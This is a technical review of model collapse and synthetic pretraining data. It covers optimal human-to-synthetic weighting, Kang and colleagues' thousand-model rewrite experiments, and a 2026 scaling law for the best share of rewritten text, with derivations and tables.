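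The best weight follows from a short calculation. Take the squared error of one fresh human sample as 1, and let E be the model's squared error once it has stopped changing from round to round. A synthetic sample of the same size has an error of E + 1, because it inherits the model's error and adds its own sampling noise. The best average of two independent estimates weights each in inverse proportion to its squared error. The human sample therefore gets a weight of (E + 1)/(E + 2), and the squared error of the combination happens to be the same fraction. Since the error has stopped changing,

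E = (E + 1)/(E + 2), so E² + E = 1 and E = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618

The human weight is 0.618, the golden-ratio weight mentioned earlier, and the synthetic weight w is 0.382. The error is also 0.618, which is 38% lower than with the fresh human sample alone. A developer who chose the best weight separately in each round would use human weights of 2/3, 5/8, 13/21 and so on, which quickly approach 0.618.

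The number changes when the samples differ in size. For n human and m synthetic examples per round, with k = n/m, He and colleagues found that the best human weight is

1 − w* = [√(k² + 4k) − k]/2

The error relative to one fresh human sample again equals this weight. If the learner pools all the examples instead, their general formula reduces to a relative error of 1/(1 + r).

| Synthetic share r | Best human weight | Error at that weight | Error with pooling |
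|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Pooling is nearly optimal when the human and synthetic samples are the same size, but it gives the human examples too little weight when the synthetic share is high. He et al. proved that the formula also holds for large samples in logistic regression and several other standard problems.

The golden ratio is a poor guide to pretraining mixtures because it assumes that developers discard old human data. A developer who kept every human sample and used no synthetic data would have a relative error of 1/2 after two rounds and 1/10 after ten. The calculation also assumes that the model can represent the human distribution exactly, that it generates faithful random samples, and that each round supplies the same amount of fresh human data.

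In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur tested whether the ratio also holds for models with more parameters than examples. They analysed a linear model that fits every training label exactly with the smallest possible coefficients. Each round uses the same inputs, with a new human label and a new synthetic label for each. The bias does not depend on the weights, and the variance changes by the same factor as in He and colleagues' problem. The best human weight is therefore again 0.618 for a wide range of input distributions.

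A ridge penalty changes the best weight on human data, because labels generated from the model's shrunken predictions pass the shrinkage on to the next model. In the cases that Garg and colleagues analysed, this weight is always at least 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows. It is also larger when the signal is strong relative to the noise, because shrinkage then removes more useful information.

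If the original human labels are reused instead of collecting new ones, the variance is 1/(1 − w²) times what it would be with human labels alone, where w is the synthetic weight. The best synthetic weight is therefore zero.

### When retraining improves a model

Sample sizes usually grow from one model to the next. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derived the effect of changing sample sizes and human shares in a simple language model, which estimates the next-token probabilities in a given context by counting. If round t has n_t examples and a synthetic share of r_t, the expected squared error R_t is

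R_t = V/n_t + (1 − 1/n_t) · r_t² · R_(t−1)

V is now the variance from a single example. The first term is the new sampling error, and the second is the error inherited through the synthetic examples. If the sample size and synthetic share stay constant, R_t approaches about R_0/(1 − r²), where R_0 is the error of the first, all-human model. This limit is 1.33 times R_0 at r = 0.5 and 5.3 times R_0 at r = 0.9.

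He and colleagues' formula describes the same process but makes it look beneficial, because it compares the final error with that of a model trained on only the human examples. At r = 0.9, the final error is 0.53 times that of a model trained on just the human tenth, but 5.3 times that of a model trained on an entirely human sample of the same total size. Adding synthetic examples to the same human ones therefore reduces the error here, though using human examples in their place would reduce it further.

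If the total sample grows without limit, the error falls to zero at any fixed synthetic share below 100%. In the regression results in the previous section, the error stayed above a fixed level because the generator's faults were fixed. Here each generator learns from more data than the last, so its faults shrink. Real generators may have faults that more data does not correct, such as limited size or truncated sampling, and the formula does not include these.

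The sample may have to grow quickly for every model to improve on the one before. Growth by a factor slightly above 1/(1 − r²) per round is enough to guarantee this. That threshold is 1.33 at r = 0.5 and 5.3 at r = 0.9. Bakshi and Chakraborty also proved that the error can reach zero while the human share shrinks towards zero. For example, the human share can fall as 1/t if the total sample grows as t², so the amount of new human text must still grow in proportion to t.

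Without fresh human data, a larger synthetic sample can only limit the loss of accuracy. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output and the sample doubles every round, the error stays below twice R_0. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves more generally that fast enough growth keeps the final estimate close to the truth. But suppose the synthetic data depends only on the first human sample and a known generation process. Bakshi and Chakraborty showed that, for any convex loss, an estimator that uses the synthetic data can then be matched or beaten by one that uses the human sample alone. The second estimator averages the first one's estimates over all the synthetic data sets the process might have produced.

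This result does not mean that ordinary training on the first sample is always best, and it does not apply if people correct or select the generated text, because correction and selection add new information. A model can also receive human information indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another's output and finds that a model trained only on synthetic data avoids collapse if all its sources are stable.

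Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small GPT-2-style model on film plots from Wikipedia, starting with 1,000 plots. Perplexity on unseen plots rose steeply when later models trained only on synthetic text. When synthetic plots accumulated alongside the original ones, the model deteriorated little but did not improve. Two other plans added new human plots each round, one at a constant share and the other at a falling share. At least one of these plans improved the model.

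Their description does not make clear which, because it gives the constant human share as both 25% and 75% and lists the falling-share plan both among the failures and as the success. By their formula, both should eventually beat the first model, although this would take about eight rounds at a constant human share of 25%.

### When the source of each example is unknown

Developers cannot apply He and colleagues' weights to web text that isn't labelled as human-written or synthetic. Amin and colleagues assumed that the learner keeps all past data, that a share r of each new batch is synthetic, and that nothing marks the synthetic examples. In their mean-estimation problem, counting all examples equally gives a squared error that falls as 1/t over t rounds when r is below one half. When r is above one half, the error falls more slowly, as t^(−2(1 − r)). At r = 0.9, ten times as many rounds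 reduce the error by about 37%, compared with 90% at the 1/t rate.

At r = 1 the factor is again π²/6, and the learner would do better to use only the first, all-human batch. Amin and colleagues proved that giving extra weight to the first batch also helps when r is below 1 but close enough to it. To apply this weighting, the learner needs to know only the date of each batch.

In classification, equal weighting can fail completely. Suppose a rare kind of input is missing from the first human sample and the first model predicts the wrong label for it. Each later example of this input repeats that wrong label with probability r and has the correct label with probability 1 − r. A learner that minimises training errors picks the more common label, so if r is above one half, it may keep picking the wrong one forever. If the two labels are tied, the wrong label takes the lead with the next example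 and never loses it with probability 2r − 1, which is 80% at r = 0.9.

Amin and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem at any synthetic share below 100%. It compares each label with the previous model's prediction. If the two differ, the label must be human, which reveals an error in the previous model. This requires error-free human labels and access to the previous model. The test doesn't work for ordinary text, because a sentence can have many correct continuations.

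Estimates of r for the web are uncertain. Bakshi and Chakraborty cite a figure of 5% for Wikipedia from Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff's *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), but that figure covers only newly created articles. Brooks and colleagues calibrated two AI detectors to a 1% false positive rate on articles from before GPT-3.5, and the detectors flagged just over 5% of new English articles.

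The true share of synthetic articles depends on how many the detectors missed. If they caught every one, a flagged rate of 5% implies a true share of about 4%. If they caught half, it implies about 8%. Wikipedia's editors also remove poor articles, so the share on less closely supervised sites could be much higher.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for the claim that ChatGPT produces a thousandth of humanity's words each day. Most of those words appear in private conversations, so the figure is little help in estimating how much web text is model-generated.

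Detectors can lower r without identifying every synthetic document. Suppose half of a corpus is synthetic, and a detector discards 1% of the human documents and 70% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic share of the remaining documents is then 23%, by Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula. However, even an ideal detector makes more mistakes as generated text gets closer to human writing.

### What counts as model collapse

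Researchers who agree on an experiment's results can still disagree about whether the model collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same curve as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

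The table applies four of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues identified to replacement and accumulation without new human data.

| Meaning of collapse | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes, in regression | No, at most 1.65 times the first model's |
| Any rise in error | Yes | Yes in regression, no in the story models |
| More data no longer lowers the error | Yes | Yes in regression |
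| Rare material disappears | Yes, in the counting model | To some extent, in the face images |

The other four meanings are a catastrophic rise in error, a general loss of variety, the blurring or loss of whole categories, and the appearance of material unlike anything in the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the OPT-125M experiment shows collapse only in the last of these senses, because the models' perplexity levelled off and the later models mostly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability.

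Different kinds of damage can also have different causes. When each model estimates a normal distribution from the previous model's samples, the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean shifts a little in a random direction each round, not because the variance shrinks.

He et al. use another definition, under which a model collapses if its final error stays above some fixed level no matter how large the samples are. Bakshi and Chakraborty use a stricter standard, which counts any final error above the first model's as collapse. By that standard, accumulation in regression causes collapse, although its error is bounded. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

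Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error as long as synthetic text accumulates alongside human text. They do expect models to lose some rare material, but cannot say how much or how quickly. Several of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their forecast is not an independent assessment of that work. Test loss also appears to stabilise when developers train on a limited sample of the accumulated text, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

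## Meta's thousand-model test of synthetic shares in pretraining

In ordinary pretraining, a developer trains a model once, on web text that may include text rewritten by an existing model. Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested different shares of synthetic text under these conditions. They trained more than 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 200 billion tokens.

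The human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. For the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, generated the rewrites and textbooks described earlier. Kang and colleagues call the encyclopedia-style versions "high-quality" rewrites. These and the question-answer rewrites average about 550 tokens. The textbooks are about 5,000 tokens each, and their prompts specified four audiences, from grade-school pupils to experts.

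Every model had the same type of architecture and the same training settings, and made one pass over its data. The test texts were WikiText-103 and 14 English domains of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources.

Each comparison held the total number of tokens fixed, so synthetic text replaced web text. This replacement often lowered the loss, whereas replacing human examples raises the error in the regression problems of the earlier sections. In those problems, the human sample comes from the target distribution and the synthetic labels follow a different rule.

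### Loss at four synthetic shares

Kang and colleagues fitted a curve of the form B/D^β + E to each of ten training mixtures for models with one billion parameters, where D is measured in billions of tokens. The table gives losses, in nats per token, calculated from their published coefficients.

| Training text | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 3.31 | 2.96 | 2.83 |
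| 33% high-quality rewrites | 3.09 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| 67% high-quality rewrites | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.54 |
| 100% high-quality rewrites | 3.43 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| 33% question-answer rewrites | 3.08 | 2.72 | 2.55 |
| 67% question-answer rewrites | 3.11 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| 100% question-answer rewrites | 3.39 | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| 33% textbooks | 3.35 | 2.88 | 2.61 |
| 67% textbooks | 3.56 | 3.05 | 2.74 |
| 100% textbooks | 4.20 | 3.65 | 3.27 |

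At 100 billion tokens, training on rewrites alone was no better than training on web text alone, but training on a mixture of the two gave a loss about 0.25 nats lower than either. The loss was nearly the same whether rewrites made up one third or two thirds of the mixture. Textbooks alone gave about twice the perplexity of web text. When textbooks made up one third of the mixture, the loss was higher than with web text alone up to about 20 billion tokens and lower after that. When they made up two thirds, the loss was higher than with web text alone at every budget the researchers tested.

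The two sources may be equally valuable alone but much better together because each suits different parts of the test text. For example, web text might prepare a model better for film subtitles, and rewrites for encyclopedia articles. A perfect learner trained on both could usually tell from the opening of a document which source it resembles. By the earlier ceiling, uncertainty about this adds at most 1.1 nats to its loss per document, whether rewrites make up one third or two thirds of the training documents. This would explain both the large gain from mixing and the small effect of the exact share. The published losses are averages over all the test domains, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

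### How the speed-up is calculated

Kang and colleagues' headline result is that a mixture with one third rewrites reaches the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. To reproduce this figure from the curves, take the loss L that web text reaches with a given number of tokens and find how many tokens the mixture needs to reach it:

D_mix = [B_mix / (L − E_mix)]^(1/β_mix)

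The speed-up is the number of web tokens divided by D_mix. For example, training on 100 billion web tokens gives a loss of 2.96. The mixture with one third high-quality rewrites reaches the same loss with 16.5 billion tokens, 11 billion of them web text, so the speed-up is 6.1.

This calculation counts only training tokens. Roberts and colleagues' formula, 6ND + 4·N_g·r·D, adds the compute for generating the synthetic text. With a generator of 7 billion parameters and a trained model of 1 billion, each token of the mixture takes about 2.6 times as much compute as a token of web text. The last column of the table includes this extra compute.

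| Web tokens | Tokens of the mixture for the same loss | Speed-up in tokens | Saving in compute, with generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 5.1 billion | 2.0 times | 0.8 times (a loss) |
| 50 billion | 12.6 billion | 4.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 billion | 16.5 billion | 6.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 200 billion | 20.2 billion | 9.9 times | 3.9 times |

A developer can divide the compute used to generate rewrites among many models by training them all on the same rewrites, as Kang and colleagues did. For a single small model, counting that compute removes more than half of the advantage. It also changes which synthetic share is best, as the scaling law in the next section shows.

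The speed-up grows with the budget mainly because the curve for web text flattens. The gap in loss between web text and the mixture only widens from 0.23 nats at 10 billion tokens to 0.28 at 200 billion, while the speed-up rises fivefold. According to the fitted curves, training on web text alone can never bring the loss below 2.83 nats, a level the mixture reaches at about 34 billion tokens. Beyond that point the speed-up is infinite. The gap in loss is therefore more informative than the speed-up.

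### The search for the best share

The main experiment tested only four shares, so Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to look for the best share. These models had 200 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 50 billion tokens. For each kind of synthetic text, the researchers tested shares of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

For high-quality rewrites, they report a best share of about 30% at all model sizes and data budgets. In most cases, this did better than the even mixture that Maini and colleagues suggested in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), which both kinds of rewrite were based on. For question-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the best share for rewrites.

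The 30% figure is approximate. The list of tested shares has nothing between 20% and 50%, so 30% must be an interpolation or come partly from the 33% runs in the main experiment. At 100 billion tokens, raising the share of high-quality rewrites from one third to two thirds increased the loss by only 0.02 nats, while leaving them out increased it by 0.27. These experiments are much stronger evidence for including a substantial minority of rewrites than for any particular percentage.

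The later paper *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also found that mixing in web text gave better results than synthetic text alone, for every rewriting prompt tested. With a prompt that turned web pages into tutorials, the score rose from 12.3 for tutorials alone to 14.3 for the mixture.

### Larger models

Kang and colleagues also held the data at 50 billion tokens and varied the model size. They fitted curves to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and the curves predicted the losses of 3-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.3%, or roughly 0.01 nats. The table shows how far each mixture's fitted loss lies above or below that of web text. Its last column is an extrapolation to a model more than 30 times larger than any they trained.

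| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 100 billion (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% high-quality rewrites | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| 67% high-quality rewrites | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| 100% high-quality rewrites | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| 33% question-answer rewrites | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| 67% question-answer rewrites | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| 100% question-answer rewrites | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
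| 33% textbooks | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

The researchers conclude that high synthetic shares harm larger models more. The table supports this for models trained only on rewrites, which fall further behind models trained on web text as size increases. It also supports this for question-answer rewrites, where a one-third share beats a two-thirds share by 0.01 nats at 1 billion parameters and by 0.04 nats at 3 billion. For high-quality rewrites, however, the two shares differ by about 0.02 nats at every size.

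The direction of the effect fits Li and Zou's regression theory, in which a larger model reproduces more of the mismatch between human and synthetic data. But the measured changes are only a few times the prediction error, and most of the effect comes from extrapolation.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with the larger model doing best on a higher synthetic share. With a training budget of a trillion tokens, the best share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25% for one with 6 billion. The experiment tested only those two shares and zero, and it used a different method to generate synthetic text. Its human text was also limited enough to need repeating, so the synthetic text partly replaced repeated passes over the same documents, whereas Kang and colleagues' synthetic text replaced web pages that the model had not seen. Large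 models may benefit from rewrites mainly when fresh human text is unavailable.

### The fitted irreducible losses

Kang and colleagues fitted the basic scaling law, A/N^α + B/D^β + E, to about 700 runs to estimate each mixture's irreducible loss E, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. E was highest for web text alone, second highest for question-answer rewrites alone, and lowest for the mixture with one third high-quality rewrites. Kang and colleagues use this ranking as evidence against the view that any synthetic text must eventually make a model worse.

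In the joint fit, textbooks alone have a lower irreducible loss than web text, which is hard to reconcile with the other two fits. With model size fixed at one billion parameters, the fitted limit for textbooks is 0.44 nats higher than for web text, and with data fixed at 50 billion tokens it is 0.69 nats higher. For all three fits to be right, textbooks would have to start giving a lower loss than web text far outside the tested range.

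Some of the same researchers later found that such estimates can be unreliable. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to 299 pairs of training and test sets. In 59% of the pairs, the fit assigned nearly all of the loss to the terms for model size and data, leaving E below 0.1 nats. Such a low value is impossible for real text, because E includes the entropy of the test text. These low values occurred in 82% of the pairs with fewer than 30 training runs and in 26% of those with more than 45.

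Ardalani and colleagues also fitted new curves for web text and question-answer rewrites. The irreducible losses were 1.42 for web text alone, 1.41 with one third rewrites, 1.53 with two thirds and 1.43 with rewrites alone. Web text no longer had the highest value, and three of the four were practically equal. The advantage of mixtures is well established at the scales tested, but the ranking of losses at infinite scale remains uncertain.

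### The size of the generator

Kang and colleagues tested whether a better generator writes better training text, using Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model rewrote the same Common Crawl documents with the same prompts. The researchers then trained about 200 one-billion-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each, with rewrites making up between 0.5% and 20% of the training data.

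Rewrites from the 8-billion-parameter generator consistently gave a lower loss than those from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator was no better than the 8-billion one for question-answer rewrites and consistently worse for high-quality rewrites. Kang and colleagues did not test why, but they suggest that generators may differ in how closely they follow instructions, how varied their output is and what stylistic habits they add.

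The result is useful to developers because large generators use so much compute. By Roberts and colleagues' formula, generating 20% of a one-billion-parameter model's training text with the 70-billion-parameter generator takes more than nine times as much compute as training the model. With the 8-billion-parameter generator, generation takes about as much compute as training.

However, the test used short training runs and stopped at a 20% share, below the 30% that the researchers recommend, so no model saw more than a billion synthetic tokens. The benefit of a more varied or accurate generator might appear only in longer runs, after a model has learned all it can from simpler rewrites. The test also measured only loss on human text, which may penalise a polished style without showing whether the model learned more facts.

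The minimum useful generator size is also uncertain. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the best generator was SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. The two results come from different prompts, source documents and measures, so 8 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

### Word frequencies and the distance to the test text

The error bounds in the earlier sections depend on the distance between the training and target distributions. If that distance were easy to measure, a developer could choose r without training any models. Kang and colleagues tried a simple measure, the KL divergence between the token frequencies in each training set and those in the test sets.

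Common Crawl was the closest to the test sets by this measure, but it did not produce the best models. The best mixtures did not minimise the divergence either.

This result does not contradict the bounds, which concern the distribution of whole documents. It shows that token frequencies are a poor substitute for that distribution and can make training text seem closer to the test text or further from it than it is. For example, shuffling all the words of the test text into random order would leave the token frequencies unchanged and give a divergence of zero, but a model trained on the shuffled text would learn nothing about grammar, argument or facts.

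The opposite error occurs because a language model uses context. Suppose the target consists entirely of court opinions, which make up 10% of the training documents. The training set then has a much smaller share of legal terms than the target, and the divergence in token frequencies may be large. But once a perfect learner recognises a court opinion, it will predict legal terms at the right rate. The rarity of court opinions in the training set therefore adds at most 2.3 nats per document to its loss.

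More elaborate frequency statistics have not done much better. Ardalani and colleagues measured how steeply token frequencies fall with rank in 12 differently filtered versions of Common Crawl. This slope had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the fitted data exponent β, which describes how fast the loss falls with more data, although some theories predict that the slope determines β. Two of the versions had the same slope, 1.394, but their data exponents were 0.24 and 0.18.

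Token counts did help explain particular errors. Some tokens that are common in the test sets are rare or absent in certain training sets, and models trained on those sets predict them badly. Kang and colleagues mention Danish and Turkish word fragments, but the most revealing case is the token for a full stop followed by a blank line. It is among the most frequent tokens in the test text but uncommon in their Common Crawl data. On a sample news article, the model trained only on web text had a high loss at this token.

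Layout may therefore explain part of web text's disadvantage. For example, if the token made up 0.5% of the test text and added 10 nats to the web-trained model's loss each time it appeared, the average loss would rise by 0.05 nats, about a fifth of the gap between web text and the best mixture. If a third of the training data were rewrites that used the token at the normal rate, the extra loss would fall to at most 1.1 nats per appearance. Kang and colleagues found that the average loss over the article remained stable despite such spikes, so layout is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they do not report how much of the gap it explains.

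### Unfiltered web text as the baseline

Rewriting a page removes menus and broken formatting, restores paragraphs and changes the style. Developers can do some of this cleaning with less compute by using filters, and most well-known pretraining corpora have passed through several filters. The experiment compared rewrites only with unfiltered text, so it cannot separate the benefit of synthetic text from the benefit of cleaner text.

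Ardalani and colleagues' results suggest that the second benefit could be large. They found that removing exact duplicates from a similar collection of Common Crawl pages cut the data by 17% and reduced the compute needed for a given loss about a hundredfold. That reduction is projected from fitted curves, and it results partly from a drop in the fitted irreducible loss from 0.50 to 0.05 nats, both too low to be credible. Even if the true reduction is far smaller, removing duplicates may achieve part of what Kang and colleagues attribute to rewriting. Comparing rewrites with filtered and deduplicated web text would give a fairer estimate of rewriting's benefit.

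The choice of test text also somewhat favours the rewrites. The prompt for high-quality rewrites asks for English "as in texts on Wikipedia", and two of the 15 test sets are collections of Wikipedia articles. Most of the others, such as books, patents and research abstracts, are also edited prose. The rewrites might help less, or not at all, on forum posts or product pages.

Kang and colleagues measured only loss, and they acknowledge the lack of benchmark tests as a limitation. Their conclusions about large training runs depend on curves projected to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times their largest run. They checked these curves only at 200 billion tokens, twice the largest budget used in the fit. Some of their finer comparisons depend entirely on this projection. For example, they say two thirds rewrites is slightly better than one third at large data budgets. By their coefficients, this is true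 only for question-answer rewrites, and only beyond about a trillion tokens. The difference at 8 trillion is 0.004 nats, less than half the curves' average error at 200 billion.

### The case against a general reading of the collapse theorems

Kang and colleagues present their results as evidence against some claims about model collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues had proved for regression that even a tiny fixed share of synthetic data leaves an error floor. Kang and colleagues reply that this conclusion comes from stylised models and simple language experiments. In their own experiments, making one-third or two-thirds of the training data rewrites lowered the loss at every data budget they report, and they saw no sign that the benefit would disappear at foreseeable scales.

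This is good evidence against the claim that synthetic text always makes a language model worse. It does not refute the theorem, which assumes that the human training data match the target. Unfiltered Common Crawl differs systematically from the books, articles and court opinions in the test sets, so rewrites can correct part of that bias, as in the earlier regression example with two imperfect sources.

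The theorem would apply more directly to loss on held-out text from Common Crawl. Web training text already matches that target, so a mixture should eventually do worse than web text alone. Pile-CC, one of the Pile domains, also comes from Common Crawl, although its compilers processed it differently. Kang and colleagues do not report its loss separately.

The researchers see the textbook results as largely consistent with collapse theory, because textbooks raised the loss, especially with small data budgets. The greater harm at small budgets fits the theory poorly, because in both the regression model and the model of missing rare facts, replacing human data with synthetic data does relatively more harm as the data grow. The one-third textbook mixture had a higher loss than web text at first, but a lower one beyond about 20 billion tokens. The two-thirds mixture would also overtake web text,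 at about 650 billion tokens, if the fitted curves held that far. Only the models trained entirely on textbooks showed something like an error floor, with a fitted limit well above that of web text.

The experiment also covers only one round of training. Mistral-7B was trained on human text that the new models were not trained on, and its rewrites could pass on some information from that text. A developer who used each new model to write the next one's training text would not have that outside source.

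## A 2026 scaling law for the best share of rewritten text

Kang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each mixture, ignored the compute needed to generate rewrites, and arrived at a best share of about 30%. Roberts and colleagues included the synthetic fraction r in a single formula and counted the compute for every rewritten token. They used the formula to estimate the share that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, then tested the estimate in a run 33 times larger than the runs it was based on.

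Their formula extends Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(r) + F(r, D, T)

D is the total number of training tokens, human and synthetic, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available. E(r) is the irreducible loss, or floor, for a given mixture. F is a penalty for repeating human text, which is zero when human text is plentiful. The synthetic fraction affects only E and F, so the formula assumes that rewrites change the level that the loss approaches but not the benefit of extra parameters and tokens.

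### Deriving the floor

With unlimited model size and data, the loss is the cross-entropy of the training mixture, p_r = (1 − r) · p_H + r · p_S, on the target text. To express this loss with a few parameters, Roberts and colleagues divide the target text into a part that human text covers better and a part that rewrites cover better.

1. In the part that human text covers better, they assume that rewrites are less likely by a constant factor ρ_n, which is below 1. Substituting p_S = ρ_n · p_H into the mixture gives p_r = p_H · [1 − (1 − ρ_n) · r].
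2. In the part that rewrites cover better, they assume that p_H = ρ_s · p_S, with ρ_s also below 1. The mixture there is p_r = p_S · [ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s) · r].
3. The cross-entropy is the average of −log p_r over the target. Let λ_n and λ_s be the weights of the two parts. The logarithms of p_H and p_S do not depend on r, so they go into a constant, E₀.

The result is

E(r) = E₀ − λ_n · log[1 − (1 − ρ_n) · r] − λ_s · log[ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s) · r]

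The λ_n term is the cost of removing human text, which starts at zero and grows with r. The λ_s term is the cost of having too few rewrites, which shrinks to zero at r = 1. Each term is minus the logarithm of a straight line in r, so each is convex, and so is their sum. The floor therefore has a single minimum. Setting the derivative to zero places it at

r* = [λ_s(1 − ρ_s) − λ_n(1 − ρ_n)ρ_s] / [(1 − ρ_n)(1 − ρ_s)(λ_n + λ_s)]

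If this value is below 0 or above 1, the best share is 0 or 1, respectively. When both ρ values are close to zero, r* is close to λ_s/(λ_n + λ_s), so the best mixture contains human text and rewrites in the same proportions as the two parts of the target.

### The fitted values

Roberts and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu and on rewrites of its pages by SmolLM2-1.7B, released in the FinePhrase collection. They used eleven synthetic shares from 0% to 100% and five training budgets from 3×10^18 to 9×10^19 FLOPs (floating-point operations). They also trained models on human text alone at up to 3×10^20 FLOPs.

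For the average loss on Paloma, in bits per byte (BPB), the fit gave λ_n = 0.0241, λ_s = 0.0113, ρ_n = 0.0246 and ρ_s = 0.0001. With these values, the formula for the minimum gives r* = 0.328. The table shows the two parts of the floor separately.

| Share r | Cost of removing human text | Cost of too few rewrites | Change from r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1044 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0521 | −0.0521 |
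| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0261 | −0.0758 |
| 0.328 | 0.0093 | 0.0126 | −0.0825 |
| 0.5 | 0.0161 | 0.0079 | −0.0804 |
| 1 | 0.0892 | 0 | −0.0152 |

Most of the gain of 0.0825 BPB comes from the first few rewrites, and the floor changes by only about 0.002 between r = 0.2 and r = 0.5. The row for r = 0.01 is an extrapolation, because the smallest nonzero share in these experiments was 10%. The fitted ρ_s is also the smallest value the fitting procedure allowed, so the data do not determine how steeply the floor falls near zero.

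The fitted curve bends more than the derivation can explain. If the model had to identify the source of its text again every b bytes, λ_n + λ_s could be at most 1/(b · ln 2). The fitted sum of 0.035 implies that b is at most 41 bytes, or about seven words. As explained earlier, a perfect learner would need to identify the source only about once per document. E(r) is therefore best understood as a description of how real models respond to r, which may partly reflect their limited size and data.

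The law describes the measured results well. For each compute budget and share of rewritten text, Roberts and colleagues took the loss of the best run and subtracted the loss of the best human-only run at the same budget. The 82 differences covered a 3,333-fold range of compute and lay on one curve with a typical error of 0.0044 BPB.

### The cost of generation

The best share changes with the budget because rewriting uses compute that could have gone into training. If only the floor mattered, the best share would be the same at every budget. Total compute, as given earlier, is 6ND + 4 · N_g · r · D, where N_g is the generator's size. At a fixed total, raising r lowers the floor but leaves less compute for training. At the best share, a small further increase in r would raise the error from reduced training by as much as it lowers the floor.

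The table shows results from the fitted formula for the 1.7-billion-parameter generator. The second column gives the best model size for human text alone, and the last column gives an approximate solution.

| Total compute | Model size | Cost of generating a token, relative to training on it | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^18 FLOPs | 0.29 billion | 3.9 | about 5% |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 1.9 billion | 0.6 | about 21% |
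| 10^22 FLOPs | 22 billion | 0.05 | about 32% |

Roberts and colleagues likewise report that the optimum rises from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at the largest. The main reason is that the trained model grows while the generator stays the same size, so generation takes up a small share of the total compute. Diminishing returns also contribute, because giving up 1% of the training compute raises the loss less in a large run than in a small one.

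The formula counts operations, but generation takes more hardware time per operation than training does. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the paper that introduced FinePhrase, reports that generating the dataset's 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 hours of H100 processor time. Using the formula's operation count, each processor performed about 63 trillion useful operations per second, or about 6% of its peak rate. Training usually achieves several times that rate. If the formula counted six times as many operations for generation, to account for the extra hardware time, the best share at 10^22 FLOPs would fall from 32% to about 28%. The effect would be larger for small models.

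### Four models with 22 billion parameters

To test the forecast, Roberts and colleagues trained four models at 10^22 FLOPs, each with 21.9 billion parameters and 76 billion training tokens. The models differed only in the synthetic share. All columns except accuracy are in BPB, where lower is better.

| Share r | Paloma | Question answering | Question-answering accuracy | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
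| 0 | 1.061 | 0.731 | 61.9% | 1.328 | 1.042 |
| 0.32 | 0.983 | 0.700 | 62.2% | 0.842 | 0.587 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.698 | 62.0% | 0.820 | 0.568 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 0.719 | 59.4% | 0.800 | 0.529 |

The predicted share of 32% gave the lowest loss on Paloma. However, it beat an even mixture by only 0.005 BPB, and the test included no shares between 0% and 32% or between 32% and 50%. The results therefore support a broad range around one third much more than 32% in particular. They are also strong evidence against both extremes.

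The gain at this size also counts against a forecast by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026). They used a measure called token effectiveness to project that paraphrases stop helping models above 7 billion parameters.

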